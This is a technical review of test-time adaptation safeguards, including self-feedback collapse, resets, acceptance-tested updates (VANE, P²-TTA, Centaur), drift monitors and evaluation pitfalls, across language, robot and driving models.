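In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) let updates from models' own output persist, then separated the possible causes of the resulting harm. Their language models wrote 105 chunks of text and trained on each chunk after writing it. The researchers periodically measured how well the models predicted human-written text. By the end, the smallest model's loss had risen by 3.01 more than that of a copy that discarded its updates, so it typically gave the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability that the copy did.

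Next, a frozen copy of the model wrote all the training text while the model kept learning from it. This removed 98.3% of the damage. The model still trained on machine-written text, but its updates could no longer affect that text, so most of the damage must have come from the feedback between the model's updates and its later training text.

The distance the weights moved was a poor guide to the damage. They moved further when the frozen copy wrote the training text than in the closed loop, and furthest when the model trained on human text, which improved the model. Improvement on the training text was no better a guide. After earlier closed-loop updates, one more update lowered the loss on its training text by 0.035 on average but raised the loss on the next human passage by 0.038.

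Independent data can interrupt the loop if it arrives often enough. Replacing 33 of the 105 chunks with human text at even intervals left about 6% of the damage, while supplying the same 33 chunks in bursts left about 60%. A robot might similarly benefit more from one measured stop every few minutes than from a long calibration session each evening.

Luo and colleagues also ran an ALFWorld agent through 274 tasks and kept its updates from one task to the next. Without updates, the agent solved 86.8% of the last 134 tasks, which came from the benchmark's "unseen" group. When it kept every update, it solved none of them in two of three runs, and halving the size of the updates didn't prevent this. Wang and colleagues saw nothing so severe in the same simulated household, probably in large part because they reset the agent after each attempt.

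### Older safeguards and how they have fared

Researchers developed the first safeguards for image classifiers:

- EATA (2022) filters its training samples. It gives more weight to confident predictions, skips images whose predictions resemble earlier ones, and penalises movement away from the original weights. ETA is the same method without the penalty.
- CoTTA (2022) trains the model to match a teacher, a slowly changing average of the model's own past weights. At every step, it also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values.
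- SAR (2023) looks for a flat minimum, a parameter setting around which the loss changes little, so that one noisy update does less damage. It resets the model when its predictions become extremely confident.
- RDumb (2023) is ETA with a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps.

Press and colleagues proposed RDumb as a simple baseline, but it matched or beat all the more elaborate methods they tested. Among the earlier methods designed to resist collapse, only EATA outperformed the unadapted model at all three difficulty levels of the original CCC streams. With a vision transformer, however, EATA scored 38.5% at medium difficulty, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%.

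Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran the methods on the same streams in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. The table shows the percentage accuracy of these methods and of the paper's own method, ASR.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
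| RDumb | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

EATA had scored 8.7% on the hard streams in the 2023 tests, so its collapse there depends partly on the implementation.

ASR resets the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated. It averages the model's scores over a batch, turns them into class probabilities p_c and calculates

C = Σ p_c log p_c

C rises as probability concentrates in one class. It is −1.39 when four classes are equally likely, and −0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. When C exceeds its own running average, ASR restores the layers nearest the output, and a larger excess makes it restore more of them. On hard streams where conditions lasted for random periods, periodic resets lowered the accuracy of ROID, another adaptation method, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's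 settings on a small part of one hard stream, which may favour ASR on that stream.

A robot parked in front of a wall would also produce concentrated predictions, which could trigger a needless reset. Lim and colleagues found that needless resets improved accuracy in their test, but one could erase what a robot had learned about braking. Resets in general can discard useful learning. Luo and colleagues found that resetting after every eight chunks removed 94% of the closed-loop damage but preserved only 44% of the benefit of training on human text. Resetting after every 32 chunks left 64% of the damage.

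*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that when conditions recur, its method, PeTTA, beat periodic resets at every reset frequency tried. But Lim and colleagues found that PeTTA did worse than RDumb at all three levels of CCC. The results may disagree because the 2023 paper added resets to a different adaptation method, RoTTA.

Averaged teachers have done poorly on long streams. CoTTA updates its teacher by

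θ_teacher ← 0.999 θ_teacher + 0.001 θ_student

where the student is the model being trained. After 1,000 steps, the original weights make up 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of the teacher, and after 5,000 steps less than 1%. By then, the student's mistakes have entered the teacher, which passes them back as training targets.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested CoTTA's loss without its other safeguards on a sequence of image corruptions. Accuracy was 27.3% for one pass but averaged 7.9% when they repeated the sequence 20 times, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. With a teacher frozen at the original weights, accuracy was 28.8% for one pass and 31.3% over 20. In the full CoTTA method, slower averaging only postponed the failure. A teacher that changed ten times more slowly beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell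 well behind it over 100.

These tests all used image classifiers. A robot would also act on a bad update until the next reset, and could cause a collision that the reset can't undo.

### How VANE tests an update before using it

VANE, which Ji and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps an update away from the robot until later observations support it.

To reduce interference, VANE stores eight latent prompts. A router network gives each one a probability based on the current image and instruction, and the policy receives a mixture of the two likeliest:

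p = (q₁P₁ + q₂P₂) ÷ (q₁ + q₂)

If the probabilities q₁ and q₂ are 0.5 and 0.3, prompt P₁ makes up 62.5% of the mixture and P₂ makes up 37.5%. Only the prompts change during use. Related tasks can share a prompt, and tasks that need opposite corrections can use different ones.

The learning signal comes from predicting what the camera will show. A frozen video model, V-JEPA 2, turns each image into feature vectors. A second network uses the current vectors, the prompt and the planned actions to predict the vectors eight steps later. When the later image arrives, the loss is the mean squared error between the predicted and actual vectors.

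VANE proposes an update only when the policy's attention shifts abruptly. Attention weights determine how much each part of the image contributes to an action. If a_t lists these weights at step t, the shift is

Δ = ½ Σ |a_t − a_{t−1}|

averaged over the network's layers. It is 0 if the weights stay the same and 1 if they move entirely to other parts of the image. In the run that Ji and colleagues show, attention shifted sharply when the gripper touched an object and closed on it. They present only this one run, so it is unclear how reliably the trigger finds such moments.

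After a trigger, VANE handles the candidate update in these steps:

1. It copies the prompts and takes one gradient step on the copy, using the prediction error in the 32 parts of the image that get the most attention. The old prompts continue to control the robot.
2. As later images arrive, it calculates the prediction errors of the old and new prompts on four pairs of present and future images. Both versions receive the same images and the same random noise.
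3. It calculates the relative improvement R = (L_old − L_new) ÷ L_old. For example, a fall in the loss from 0.40 to 0.38 gives R = 0.05.
4. It commits the new prompts if the average loss in the 32 selected parts improves, the average loss over the whole image gets no worse, and at least three of the four pairs improve in the selected parts. Otherwise it discards them.

VANE saves or discards the training algorithm's running averages together with the prompts. If the task ends before the test does, VANE discards the candidate.

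The old prompts choose the actions during the test, so a candidate can't influence the evidence used to judge it. But the candidate's own actions are never tried, so the test compares only predictions. As with T³VF, a better prediction of a slide may not lead to earlier braking.

### How much VANE's updates helped

Ji and colleagues isolated the effect of testing with a model that had a single prompt and predicted future features:

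| Use of updates | Success on WidowX |
|---|---|
| No updates | 67.5% |
| Immediate update whenever a prediction could be checked | 67.5% |
| Triggered updates, all accepted | 67.3% |
| Triggered updates, accepted only after the test | 69.0% |

Updating less often helped only when VANE also tested the candidate updates. VANE accepted 19.4% of them. It needed an average of 612 backward passes per evaluation, plus 4,831 forward evaluations for the tests, while immediate updates needed 45,824 backward passes.

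Adaptation accounts for only part of the paper's headline gain of 3.2 points, from 68.0% to 71.2%. The gain compares a model with eight routed prompts and tested updates to a model with one prompt that the researchers adapted beforehand on a stored batch of observations. The eight-prompt model already scored 70.7% without any adaptation, so its updates added only 0.5 points.

The next table compares each model with its unadapted version. "Arm position" means the model predicts the arm's current state, as in TTT-VLA, and "future image" means it predicts visual features.

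| Prediction | Prompts | WidowX: none → tested updates | Gain in points | Google Robot: none → tested updates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm position | One | 64.3% → 65.9% | 1.6 | 73.6% → 74.0% | 0.4 |
| Arm position | Eight, routed | 67.5% → 68.8% | 1.3 | 72.3% → 71.7% | −0.6 |
| Future image | One | 67.5% → 69.0% | 1.5 | 64.2% → 65.3% | 1.1 |
| Future image | Eight, routed | 70.7% → 71.2% | 0.5 | 70.1% → 70.4% | 0.3 |

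The gains on WidowX are small but consistent, and each figure is an average over four training checkpoints. On Google Robot, the simplest design did best, and one model got worse despite the test. The runs used the same starting conditions but different random numbers, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. All the results come from simulation.

### Testing updates on the task itself

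An acceptance test can also measure task success directly. In their ALFWorld experiment, Luo and colleagues had the current agent and an updated copy attempt the same 20 validation tasks after every 25 ordinary ones. The copy replaced the agent only if it completed more of them. It did so in 12 of 36 comparisons when the updates were smaller and in 7 of 36 when they were larger.

None of these runs collapsed, and success on the last 134 tasks ranged from 88.1% to 94.0%. Over all 274 tasks, the averages were 83.8% and 83.2%, compared with 82.1% without updates. Three runs per setting are too few to show that this small gain is real, so the experiment is stronger evidence that testing protects the agent than that it improves the agent. P2-TTA, a method for driving models, also accepts updates only if they pass a test.

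Even when measures come from the task itself, an update can improve one and worsen another. In a simulated web shop, keeping every update raised the agent's average reward from 0.33 to 0.44 but lowered the share of fully correct purchases from 16.0% to 10.5%. A delivery robot tested only on average speed could likewise improve its score while reaching the correct door less often.

Updates that each pass a test on their own can also make the model worse when combined. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues tested 113 updates individually against the same starting model, and all of them passed. When they applied all the updates together, the loss was 1.09 higher than with no updates. Testing each update on top of those already accepted avoided this, because the test then covered the exact model that would go into use.

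### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Even a good acceptance test can miss damage that appears later. The entropy test for detecting shifts responds to any change, harmful or not, whereas Schirmer and colleagues monitor whether the model's error has grown beyond an allowed level. They track the running average

R̄_t = [R₁(p₁) + … + R_t(p_t)] ÷ t

where p_k is the version of the model in use at step k and R_k(p_k) is its expected loss on the data at that step. The alarm sounds when

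L_t > U₀ + ε

Here L_t is a lower confidence bound on the running average, U₀ is an upper confidence bound on the original model's loss on familiar data, and ε is the tolerated increase. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen α, which was 20% in the experiments.

This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't bound the error. A high L_t is strong evidence that the model has become worse, but the model may still be unsafe when L_t is low.

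Labels are missing during use, so the monitor counts uncertain predictions instead. For classification errors, its bound is

error rate ≥ share of uncertain predictions in use − share of familiar examples that were uncertain but correct

If 30% of predictions in use are uncertain, and 4% of the familiar examples were uncertain but correct, the error rate in use is at least 26%, ignoring sampling margins. With an original error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, this exceeds the 15% limit and triggers the alarm.

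The method depends on several conditions:

- The loss has a known maximum.
- Data from different steps are independent, though their distribution may change.
- Correct but uncertain predictions are no more common in use than on familiar data, except where confident mistakes make up the difference.
- The system has labelled familiar examples, 1,000 in these experiments, and uses them to recalculate what counts as "uncertain" whenever the model changes. Tent makes all predictions more confident, so a fixed threshold would gradually stop flagging mistakes.

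Nobody can verify the third condition without labels from the new environment. Schirmer and colleagues checked it afterwards and found that it usually held for adapted models after a short warm-up. With four adaptation methods, the alarm went off within 25 steps on severely noisy images and did not go off on familiar ones. It also detected the collapse they had caused with the large step size. It missed a severe shift when the method adapted only the classification layer, but detected it after they replaced the uncertainty measure with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class.

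A running average also reacts slowly after a long good period. If a robot misses its stopping point in 10% of its first 1,000 stops and in 50% of the stops after that, the average takes another 143 stops to rise above 15%. Restarting the average after each committed update would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Near-duplicate camera frames undermine this guarantee, as they do for the entropy test. A delivery robot could instead record whether it stopped within half a metre of each door. These records would serve as labels, so the robot could use the version of the monitor that needs no assumption about uncertain predictions. Stops are also closer to independent than frames are, though stops on the same wet paving are still related.

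### A procedure for updates

These results support handling every lasting update in a fixed order:

1. Snapshot. Save the current parameters, the training algorithm's records, any running feature statistics and the conditions in which this version worked. Keep the original model where no update can overwrite it.
2. Propose. Calculate the update on a copy while the old version controls the robot. Work on one candidate at a time, and discard it if the parameters in use have changed since the calculation began.
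3. Test. Compare the old version with the complete candidate on observations that the update didn't train on. Include recordings of familiar conditions and of every task that shares the parameters, and measure the outcome that matters, such as the stopping error. Where a change could affect safety, also try the candidate's actions in simulation or at low speed in a closed area. Data that an attacker could influence shouldn't decide the result.
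4. Commit. Switch to the whole candidate between two control steps, preferably while the robot is standing still. If the test is inconclusive, keep the old version.
5. Watch. Track measured outcomes, the concentration of predictions and repeated failures. Lower the robot's speed limit until the new version has completed enough stops to judge.
6. Restore. If performance falls, return to the last version that worked, and delete the training data that the faulty version collected. If the restored version fails too, try the original model. If that also fails, the cause probably lies in the surroundings or the hardware, so the robot should stop and call a person.

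## A worked case: a driving model in fog and sensor noise

P²-TTA, a method for cars, implements part of this procedure, including the test before an update takes effect. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies it to end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images into a planned path. UniAD, one such model, has perception layers that detect other road users and a planner that uses the output of those layers. Fog can therefore spoil the plan by degrading perception. If the model only weakly detects a parked van, it may plan a path through it.

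Most of the tests used nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. Fang and colleagues added artificial noise, fog, snow or brightness changes to the images, at the highest of five severity levels. P²-TTA starts each recorded scene with the original parameters and keeps adapting them until the scene ends.

### One frame, step by step

When a new frame arrives, P²-TTA works through these steps:

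1. **Perception entropy.** It measures how uncertain the perception layers are. For N outputs, each with a confidence q between 0 and 1, the loss is

   L_perc = (1/N) Σ [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

   An output of 0.6 for "car" contributes 0.67, and an output of 0.9 contributes 0.33.

2. **Position error.** It returns to the previous frame's input and uses the current parameters to predict where the car should be now. It compares this prediction p̂ with the measured position p:

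   L_pos = ‖p̂ − p‖²

   If the model predicted 5.0 metres of forward movement and the car moved 4.6, the loss is 0.16.

3. **Candidate update.** It adds the two losses with equal weight and takes one gradient step. The step changes only the scales and offsets of selected normalisation layers. In UniAD these are 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters, or 0.023%. The average over six models is about 0.011%, not the 0.11% in the paper's abstract.

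4. **Projection.** It limits each changed parameter to within 0.005 of a reference value θ*, which is a running average of earlier accepted values:

   θ̂ = the value closest to θ′ between θ* − 0.005 and θ* + 0.005

   If the reference is 1.000 and the step proposes θ′ = 1.010, the candidate becomes 1.005.

5. **Acceptance or rollback.** It recalculates L_pos with the candidate. If the loss is lower than with the old parameters, the candidate takes over. Otherwise the method restores the old parameters and the training algorithm's records.

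6. **New reference.** It moves the reference a fifth of the way towards the resulting parameters:

   θ*_new = 0.8 θ* + 0.2 θ

   In the example, an accepted value of 1.005 moves the reference to 1.001.

The model then plans its next movement with the accepted or restored parameters.

The projection limits sudden changes but allows slow drift, because the reference moves too. A parameter pushed in the same direction at every step can move 0.039 in 35 frames, nearly eight times the limit for one step. The acceptance test is weaker than the one in VANE, which waits for later images. P²-TTA tests each candidate on the position it has just trained on. This can catch a step that was too large, or one where the entropy loss made planning worse, but it gives no independent evidence that the next plan will be better.

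### Working out the recovery rate

The recovery rate is the share of the performance lost to a distribution shift that adaptation wins back. For a measure M where lower is better,

recovery = (M_noisy − M_adapted) ÷ (M_noisy − M_clean)

Trajectory error is the distance between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over plans for one, two and three seconds ahead. Under severe Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount, UniAD's error rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25:

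(1.38 − 1.25) ÷ (1.38 − 0.94) = 0.13 ÷ 0.44 = 29.5%

The collision rate, the share of plans that would hit a recorded road user, rose from 0.29% to 0.95% and then fell to 0.72%:

(0.95 − 0.72) ÷ (0.95 − 0.29) = 0.23 ÷ 0.66 = 34.8%

Even with adaptation, the model's collision rate is about 2.5 times the clean rate, so a car using it would need to slow down or hand over control in such noise.

Fang and colleagues found improvements in all six models they tested. The last two columns give the clean, noisy and adapted values.

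| Model | Recovery, error | Recovery, collisions | Trajectory error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoIRL-AD | 94.8% | 27.3% | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.25 / 0.23 |
| ST-P3 | 34.3% | 31.3% | 3.28 / 5.29 / 4.60 | 1.61 / 5.13 / 4.03 |
| UniAD | 29.5% | 34.8% | 0.94 / 1.38 / 1.25 | 0.29 / 0.95 / 0.72 |
| SparseDrive | 26.5% | 45.5% | 1.13 / 1.50 / 1.40 | 0.30 / 1.30 / 0.85 |
| DistillDrive | 18.2% | 12.5% | 0.58 / 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.07 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
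| DiffusionDrive | 15.0% | 28.6% | 0.57 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.29 / 0.23 |

The average recovery is 36.4% for trajectory error and 30.0% for collisions. Excluding CoIRL-AD lowers the trajectory average to 24.7%. Noise increased that model's error by only 2 centimetres, and adaptation reversed nearly all of the increase.

### Fog, snow and errors in the measured position

Some of the fog recovery percentages also look large because fog caused only small losses. Fog raised UniAD's trajectory error by only 9 centimetres, so a recovery of 33.3% amounts to 3 centimetres. The next table gives UniAD's noisy and adapted values alongside the average recovery over all six models. The last row combines motion blur with errors in the car's measured position (typically 1 metre) and heading (typically 2 degrees).

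| Condition | UniAD error (m) | UniAD collisions (%) | Average recovery, error | Average recovery, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1.03 → 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.31 | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 1.18 → 1.13 | 0.97 → 0.84 | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.33 → 0.32 | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Localisation noise and blur | 1.68 → 1.25 | 1.30 → 0.32 | 22.0% | 30.4% |

Localisation noise is a hard test for P²-TTA because the method uses the measured position as its training target. UniAD recovered 57.5% to 72.1% of its lost trajectory accuracy at the three lower noise severities. When typical errors reached 2 metres and 5 degrees, recovery dropped to 3.9%. At 4 metres and 10 degrees it was −0.3%, although the collision rate still fell from 2.68% to 1.43%. A car that loses its satellite signal among tall buildings should therefore pause this kind of update.

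Fang and colleagues also tested adaptation without artificial corruption, by training SparseDrive only on Boston data and running it in three districts of Singapore. In One-North, adaptation cut trajectory error from 1.06 to 0.90 metres and the collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%. In Holland Village, it cut trajectory error only from 1.32 to 1.25 metres and the collision rate from 0.51% to 0.47%.

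Adaptation also takes time to help. UniAD showed no recovery in the first five frames of a scene. Recovery then rose from 16.6% in frames 6–10 to 27.0% in frames 31–35. A car that drives into a fog bank would get no benefit at first, when the driver or the software has had the least time to react.

### Which parts of the method matter

Fang and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured UniAD's recovery under severe noise:

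| Losses | Safeguards | Recovery, error | Recovery, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | None | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Position | None | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| Both | None | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Entropy | All | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Position | All | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| Both | All | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Both | All except the averaged reference | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Both | All except projection | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| Both | All except the acceptance test | 21.5% | −1.5% |

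With all the safeguards, the position loss alone brought the planned path closer to the recorded one but made collisions slightly more common. A path can be closer to the driver's on average and still hit a parked car. The entropy loss alone reduced collisions but barely changed the trajectory error. The safeguards helped less on ST-P3, where they raised trajectory recovery from 27.9% to 34.3% but lowered collision recovery from 32.1% to 31.3%.

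The choice of losses also explains much of the advantage over older methods. When EATA, SAR, Tent and similar methods minimised only perception entropy, the best results among them were 9.1% for trajectory error and 16.7% for collisions. Fang and colleagues then gave the older methods both losses:

| Method with both losses | Recovery, error | Recovery, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 15.6% | 10.5% |
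| SAR | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| CoTTA | 2.5% | 19.8% |
| EATA | 13.5% | 31.8% |
| EATA without its penalty on movement | 6.6% | 32.8% |
| P²-TTA | 29.5% | 34.8% |

P²-TTA clearly does best on trajectory error, but its two-point lead in collisions is too small to mean much. Tent with both losses is nearly the same procedure as P²-TTA without its safeguards, yet collision recovery was 10.5% in one experiment and 21.2% in the other.

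On A800 data-centre processors, adaptation took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame across the six models and 47.2 milliseconds for UniAD. UniAD's time is almost half of a 100-millisecond control step, and a car's own computer would probably be slower. DiffusionDrive averaged 16.4 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 18.4, so some frames must have taken far longer than the average.

### The recorded driver supplies the answer

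In nuScenes, a person drove the car, and the model's plans have no effect on where it goes. The measured position p is therefore the position that the human driver chose:

L_pos = ‖p̂ − p_driver‖²

A model minimises this kind of error when it learns to imitate a driver. P²-TTA never uses later frames from the recording, but each new position works like an expert label for the previous frame.

On the road, the car would follow the model's own plan. Its position would then be p̂ + e, where e is the amount by which the car misses the plan, and the loss becomes

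L_pos = ‖(p̂ − (p̂ + e))‖² = ‖e‖²

Suppose fog makes the model steer towards the kerb, and the car follows the plan exactly. Then e and the loss are both zero, even though the plan is bad. The acceptance test would reject every update, including one that would have steered the car back into its lane, because no candidate can have a loss below zero.

Real cars never follow a plan exactly, and e contains useful information about grip or worn brakes, but it doesn't measure whether the plan was good. On unmodified images, adaptation reduced trajectory error by 1.9% and collisions by 3.4% on average over five models. A delayed expert label would produce this improvement even without any shift, but a helpful entropy step could too.

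Trajectory error on recordings has other weaknesses as a measure of driving. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that models tested on nuScenes based their plans largely on the car's own speed, acceleration and turning, and made less use of their cameras. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared trajectory error with driving scores from a simulator in which the model controls the car. Across seven models, the rank correlation was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. UniAD had the lowest trajectory error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

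### When the model drives

In a closed-loop test, the model's actions determine what it sees next. Such a test can show whether P²-TTA helps when there is no human driver's path to learn from. Fang and colleagues ran five models under severe noise in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Each cell gives the clean, noisy and adapted results.

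| Model | Driving score | Successful routes out of 10 | Routes with a collision out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 / 38.7 / 43.7 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 5 / 7 / 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 / 52.1 / 56.0 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 6 / 7 / 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 / 40.6 / 45.3 | 6 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 8 / 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 / 50.0 / 59.3 | 4 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 / 68.6 / 74.2 | 7 / 4 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 3 |

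The driving score rose for all five models, by 5.7 points on average. Over the 50 runs, successes rose from 12 to 15, and runs with a collision fell from 33 to 28. These results make it less likely that the method is useless or harmful once the model drives, but they are weak evidence of a benefit because the test used only ten of the benchmark's 220 routes. Also, where Fang and colleagues had results from several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score, which favours adaptation.

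Scores also vary from run to run. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that one unchanged model got the same score on only 149 of 219 routes when tested twice. At that rate, about three routes in ten would change score without any adaptation.

Fang and colleagues did not report closed-loop tests with each loss alone, so the gains could come entirely from perception entropy. They gave only one closed-loop example for UniAD, the model they studied most closely on recordings. Without adaptation it sideswiped a car that cut in, and with adaptation it finished the route. The models also scored well below the current best before adaptation. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports a driving score of 97.7 on Bench2Drive with clean images.

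Two nuScenes scenes show different ways an update can fail. In one, run with non-standard settings, the adapted path overshot the driver's recorded path and ended up on its other side. In the other, the path became smoother but moved further from the driver's. Although some scenes got worse, those with a large initial error tended to improve most, partly because a small error leaves little room for improvement.

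### Reducing uncertainty about direction

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, doesn't need a measured position, so it can't take its answers from the recorded driver. It starts from Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores 8,192 possible paths and chooses the best. Minimising the entropy over all these paths would push the planner away from driving straight, because many near-identical straight paths split the score between them.

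Centaur therefore samples 100 paths and sorts them into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. It adds up the scores in each group, divides each sum by the total to get five probabilities, and minimises their entropy H.

Suppose the planner chooses a path slightly to the left because that path has a very high score, while the other slight-left paths score badly. Lowering H tends to reduce the outlier's score, so the planner can choose a safer direction. Before each plan, Centaur takes one gradient step on the part of the network that scores paths, using the average gradient from the last four frames. These gradients all come from earlier frames, so a second processor can calculate them while the first one plans.

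Sima and colleagues tested Centaur on NAVSIM, which simulates each planned path for four seconds while other road users follow their recorded movements. The result is a score out of 100:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) ÷ 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions, DAC whether it stays on the road, TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap, C its comfort and EP its progress. Centaur raised the planner's score from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. Switching instead to a preset safe path whenever H was high lowered the score to 64.2, because the car hardly moved.

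Centaur raised the score from 56.5 to 74.1 on 229 difficult frames. On the 39 bad-weather frames, it raised the score from 35.7 to 60.2, but an older camera-only planner scored 62.8 without adaptation. On the 11 frames where the car had to yield, Centaur lowered the score from 71.6 to 59.3.

Like other entropy methods, Centaur can't correct a planner that is confidently wrong. When Sima and colleagues used high H as a warning, they caught 62.8% of the frames in which the plan scored zero. In the rest, the planner failed without being especially uncertain. A close variant of Centaur increased the time per plan from 244 to 313 milliseconds on an A100 processor. Running it only on uncertain frames cut this to 280 milliseconds.

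P²-TTA helped much less on NAVSIM. Under severe noise, it raised the scores of seven planners by only about 0.5 points on average, a recovery of 9.3%. DiffusionDrive, for example, fell from 88.0 to 78.1 and recovered to 78.9. The benchmark allowed a single update from three observations, so the method couldn't build up its correction over a scene. These gains aren't directly comparable with Centaur's, because Centaur was tested on images without added noise.

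NAVSIM scores track closed-loop driving better than trajectory error does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight models. But *LaWanle* (2026) points out that the model never sees a view that its own plan produced, so neither method's NAVSIM results can show closed-loop coupling. Sima and colleagues name closed-loop testing as future work.

### Adaptation in commercial cars

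When a person takes the wheel, the car's movement reflects that person's choice rather than the model's plan, which is the kind of signal P²-TTA gets from recordings. In July 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's cars would begin to remember each driver's interventions and adjust to personal preferences. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), is built around a neural network that imitates good human driving, according to the company's *Article 39*. So far, cars across the fleet have used essentially the same driving logic, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026).

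The examples so far concern parking and lane choice, not fog or failing sensors. 赵 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好*, notes that Tesla hasn't said whether the learning will happen in the car or in the cloud. The announcement is equally consistent with storing a list of preferences and with updating the model's weights. Tesla's fleet-wide collision figures don't control for weather, so they can't show how much adapting to fog would reduce collisions.

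Approval rules give manufacturers a reason to keep the driving network fixed. In 2023, a United Nations working group on vehicle rules discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper by CLEPA, an association of car-parts suppliers, and OICA, an association of car makers. The French expert welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union suggested considering a general ban on online learning in vehicles.

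## Measuring whether adaptation helped

To validate an adaptive model, engineers have to show that its updates improve it. Many published gains for VLAs are only a few percentage points, so chance, extra training or a favourable test could explain some of them.

### A fair comparison

The basic test runs one trained model with updates and the same model frozen. The result is only trustworthy under certain conditions:

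- Both versions start from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and get the same tasks, starting positions and random seeds.
- The engineers fix the step size, the number of updates and all other settings beforehand, using separate data.
- The test includes unshifted conditions, where an update has nothing to correct.
- It lasts as long as the real deployment, and earlier conditions return after an absence.
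- The results include the worst runs and the number of tasks that got worse, as well as the average.

Step size alone can determine whether adaptation helps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, studied TPT, a method that adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each picture. Accuracy differed by 5.3 points between the best and worst step sizes, while TPT's average gain on shifted photographs was 2.7 points. In TTT-VLA, Zhang, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of update steps in advance and not picking the best checkpoint afterwards.

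*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) shows how to test recurring changes. A simulated walker gets a torso three or five times heavier than normal, and the researchers score its first and second encounters with that change separately. Each encounter has its own 30 random seeds, and both versions of the controller run on every seed.

Many adaptation methods do poorly when nothing has changed. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with seven others on Cosmos Policy, a robot-arm model. RoboAda keeps the model frozen and corrects its commands. A network trained on the normal arm estimates which command would have produced the motion that occurred. If the arm moves half as far as it should, the estimate is half the command sent. RoboAda then weighs three explanations: nothing has changed, the arm scales and offsets every command, or the arm's response depends on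 its state. The explanations that best predict later estimates have the most influence on the next commands.

The other seven methods include *AdaJEPA* (2026) and *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026), which adapt a model that predicts the effects of actions. The shifts were hidden physical changes, such as a weak joint or a heavy load.

| Method | Success with shifts | Success without a shift |
|---|---|---|
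| Frozen model | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| TTT layer | 30.2% | 47.5% |
| AdaJEPA | 39.8% | 93.8% |
| Sandwich-Residuals | 42.5% | 87.5% |
| RMA-style | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| JEPA-TTT | 45.5% | 86.3% |
| ALRA | 46.8% | 95.0% |
| GrBAL | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

GrBAL raises success by 19.3 points in runs with shifts and lowers it by 13.7 points in runs without them. It therefore breaks even when 42% of runs have shifts (13.7 ÷ (13.7 + 19.3)). If only one run in ten had a shift, GrBAL would lower overall success by about 10 points.

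The comparison somewhat favours RoboAda, because its developers re-implemented the other methods, none of which was designed for models that output chunks of actions. *AdaJEPA* reports that adaptation did no harm under familiar conditions in its original setting, but the re-implemented version lost 1.2 points on Cosmos Policy and 5.6 on OpenVLA-OFT.

### Separating adaptation from other changes

An adapted system often differs from its baseline in ways other than the adaptation. *Juno* reports its adapted results separately because adaptation uses extra attempts and training. Ji and colleagues ran matched comparisons and found that most of VANE's headline gain came from its eight-prompt design.

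| Possible source of a gain | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Old and new designs after equal training, both frozen |
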